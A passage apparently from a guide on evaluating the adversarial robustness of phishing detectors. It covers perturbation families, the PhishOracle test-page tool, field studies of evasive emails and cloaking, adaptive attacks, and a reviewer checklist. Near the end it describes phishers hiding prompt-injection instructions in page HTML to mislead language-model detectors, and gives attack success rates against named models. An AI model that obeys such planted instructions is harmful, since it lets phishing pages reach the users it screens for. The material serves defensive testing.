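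Before training anything, the developer of a phishing detector can make the same comparison by editing a few dozen real pages, extracting their features again, and comparing the changes with those that the training attack makes. If the edits and the training attack change different features, the training is unlikely to help much. If they change the same ones, it may help, but the developer still has to run the test.

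The text results are the most relevant to phishing emails. Training on one synonym attack protected the models about as well against another synonym attack as against the first, but training on misspellings gave much less protection against both. Developers who train email detectors only on typos should expect a similar gap in protection against synonym attacks.

### Leaving families out of training

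No published study appears to have trained a phishing detector on some families of perturbations and tested it on families it had not seen. Such a detector might do poorly on the unseen families, because in Sabir and colleagues' tests with imitation URLs, most of the protection did not carry over even to less popular brands within the same family.

To run the test with eight families, the developer trains eight detectors, each on seven of the families, and attacks each one with the family left out of its training. The final detector can still train on all eight. The eight results give a rough idea of how that detector would handle a ninth family.

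Closely related families should be left out of training together. Hidden links and hidden text, for example, both add invisible elements. If only one is left out, a detector trained on the other may recognise it by the code that hides it, which would make the test too easy.

The developer should report results for each attack family separately, because phishers can choose whichever works best. A detector that catches 95% of pages under seven attacks and 20% under the eighth averages 86%, but a phisher who finds the eighth attack gets 80% of pages past it.

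### PhishOracle as an outside source of test pages

A developer who writes both the training edits and the test edits may overlook the same things in both. Testing on pages from someone else's tool reduces this risk. *From ML to LLM* (Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes one such tool, PhishOracle, which downloads a legitimate page and adds a random selection from 12 content changes and five visual ones. The content changes include pop-up login forms, dummy elements and transparent characters in place of spaces. The visual changes include fading, blurring, rotating or watermarking the logo. PhishOracle also makes up a look-alike address, such as `facebock-login.co`.

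The researchers retrained three existing detectors on recent pages and compared how well the detectors caught ordinary phishing pages and PhishOracle pages. They also tested a method that uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model since superseded, to identify the brand a page shows and check whether the address belongs to that brand.

| Detector | What it uses | Ordinary phishing | PhishOracle pages |
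|---|---|---|---|
| Stack model (boosted trees) | URL and HTML | 98.3% | 70.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshot | 88.4% | 72.9% |
| Phishpedia | Logo and domain | 81.6% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | HTML | 73.8% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Screenshot | 97.3% | 79.5% |

At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, the Stack model's detection rate fell from about 97% to 71%, so the threshold does not explain the drop. Gemini identified the brand correctly on one fake Yahoo page but accepted `signup-yahoo.com` as Yahoo's own address.

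Phishpedia's results show why a test should hold the false-positive rate fixed rather than precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The published figures imply 21 false alarms on 82 legitimate pages in both tests, a false-positive rate of about 26%, which is far too high. Precision still fell from 97% to 76%, because the second test had only 170 phishing pages, compared with 909 in the first, and Phishpedia caught a smaller share of them.

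These drops don't measure the effect of the edits alone. The ordinary phishing pages came from PhishTank, while PhishOracle built its pages from legitimate sites, so the two groups differ in other ways. For the Stack model, Kulkarni and colleagues took the 1,000 legitimate starting pages from the same collection that supplied its training data. The model may have trained on many of them labelled "legitimate", which would make it harder to recognise the altered copies as phishing. A developer using PhishOracle should start from sites outside the training data, and should also test a version of each page with only the login form changed. Comparing the detector's results on the two versions would show the effect of the extra edits.

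Participants in a user study mistook about 48% of the PhishOracle pages for legitimate ones. Some of the edits that fool detectors, such as a rotated logo, may therefore also make the pages deceive fewer people.

### What phishers change in practice

A test can't include every possible edit, so it should prioritize the edits that phishers use. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for cases of criminals using the gradient attacks common in research and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm caused by AI systems. A security company also supplied them with about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which its working detector had been uncertain. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. In the few others that the researchers examined closely, phishers had used tricks known for decades.

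This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but it doesn't rule out more sophisticated attacks. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "legitimate" verdict and wouldn't have been among the 9,000. The researchers say they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it relies on the earlier work and adds no new field data.

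Ji and colleagues manually reviewed 1,000 missed pages from each of six detectors. Of Phishpedia's 1,000, 19% had an outdated logo, 16% had a changed logo background, 9% had no logo and 6% had a logo in a different colour. In another 26%, the logo closely resembled the real one. Many of these scored just below the detection threshold, which the researchers say could indicate deliberate manipulation. That is weak evidence of intent, because every missed page scores below the threshold by definition. Some phishers may just have copied an old logo.

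They then made such changes themselves on copies of 110 brands' pages with look-alike addresses. Phishpedia caught 68% of the pages with the original logo, between 53% and 62% with gradient-based or similar noise in the logo, 18% with the logo's colour changed, and 11% with the logo removed. A developer who hardened Phishpedia only against noise would be addressing the smaller drop in detection.

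In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied emails that had passed commercial filters and that employees of five companies then reported over ten months. Of 5,181 malicious emails, 1,551 led to a working phishing page, and nearly three-quarters of those pages imitated the companies' own login pages. Half of the emails contained no link or other web content, and many of these tried to start a conversation.

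The median phishing domain was about 24 days old when the email arrived, and 102 of the 522 were more than 90 days old, past a common cut-off for treating a domain as new. Some emails hid the address in a QR code so that the victim would open the page on a personal phone, outside the company's defences. Many pages also tried to recognise security scanners and show them harmless content, a technique called cloaking.

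Cloaking doesn't fit any of the eight perturbation families. When cloaking sends the scanner a harmless page, the features describe the wrong page, and retraining on edited HTML won't help. Boulila and colleagues had to build a crawler that passes for an ordinary visitor to retrieve the real pages. A developer should therefore collect test pages with the crawler that the finished detector will use, and count any phishing page that the crawler fails to retrieve as a miss.

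Both the emails and the missed pages are samples of phishing that got through, so neither study measures the share of all phishing that is perturbed. The email sample is also limited to those an employee recognised. To find out whether the share exceeds the 2% in the invented example, a developer would have to check a random sample of phishing from their own traffic, including pages the detector caught.

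New detectors can also create new families of perturbations. A phisher can write instructions to a language model into a page's HTML, which is called prompt injection. A word-frequency model would treat these instructions as ordinary text, but a language model may follow them. Someone listing perturbations for the Chrome filter in 2016 would have had no reason to include prompt injection. In *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), such attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-5 and 84.7% of the time against Llama 4 Maverick. Both models now have successors. The test counted refusals and garbled answers as successes for the attacker, so a system that blocks a page whenever the model gives no clear answer would do better.

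### Attacking with knowledge of the defence

The last step is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs to beat a particular defence. For example, repeating the hidden-content attack on the retrained Northbank detector reveals no weakness. The tester therefore reads the new weights, sees that the two URL features now account for 2.8 of the page's 5.3 suspicious points, and tries a plainer address.

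Researchers often overrate a defence that they haven't tested against an attack designed for it. This happens because they adjust the defence until a known attack fails, which makes that attack the least likely to succeed. For example, Chen and colleagues' monotonic PDF detector withstood an existing attack but not one designed for it.

A detector can also stop one attack program and still be easy to evade, as Rajhans and Khawarey's tree ensemble was. In their 2025 review of attacks on tabular models, Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend testing attacks on both defended and undefended models, and adapting the attacks to each defence.

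The attack should target the defence's remaining weaknesses. For example, it can delete content if a guarantee covers only additions, or use an old domain if the detector relies on domain age. If the features are secret or random, the tester can search for a successful attack using only the detector's outputs, but should repeat the attack because a single result could be due to chance.

The tester should then combine families and raise the budget until the results stop changing. A robust detection rate at one small budget can be misleading, as TabNet's collapse under larger changes showed. The tester can also check the attack itself by letting it change every feature without limit. It can then copy a legitimate page's values exactly, so detection should fall to about the false-positive rate. If detection stays well above that, the attack program is probably missing evasions that exist.

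An adaptive attack doesn't need gradients or much computing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones. People can also attack by hand. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit, which suggests that a query count leaves out much of the effort.

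Some defences are still useful even though an adaptive attack can beat them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are valuable because such attackers are more common. The detector is also usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam defences, for example, have several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attackers who send many queries. A developer should therefore report detection under both simple and adaptive attacks, and say how much the adaptive attacker knew.

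### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

- What is the false-positive rate, and how many unrelated legitimate sites does it come from?
- Do the plain and hardened detectors have the same false-positive rate in the comparison?
- Did the attack edit real pages or emails, or only feature values? If only feature values, did it obey the domain constraints?
- What was the attack budget, and what happens when it is larger?
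- Which of the test edits also appeared in training?
- What is the detection rate for the worst perturbation family?
- Did anyone design an attack against this particular defence?
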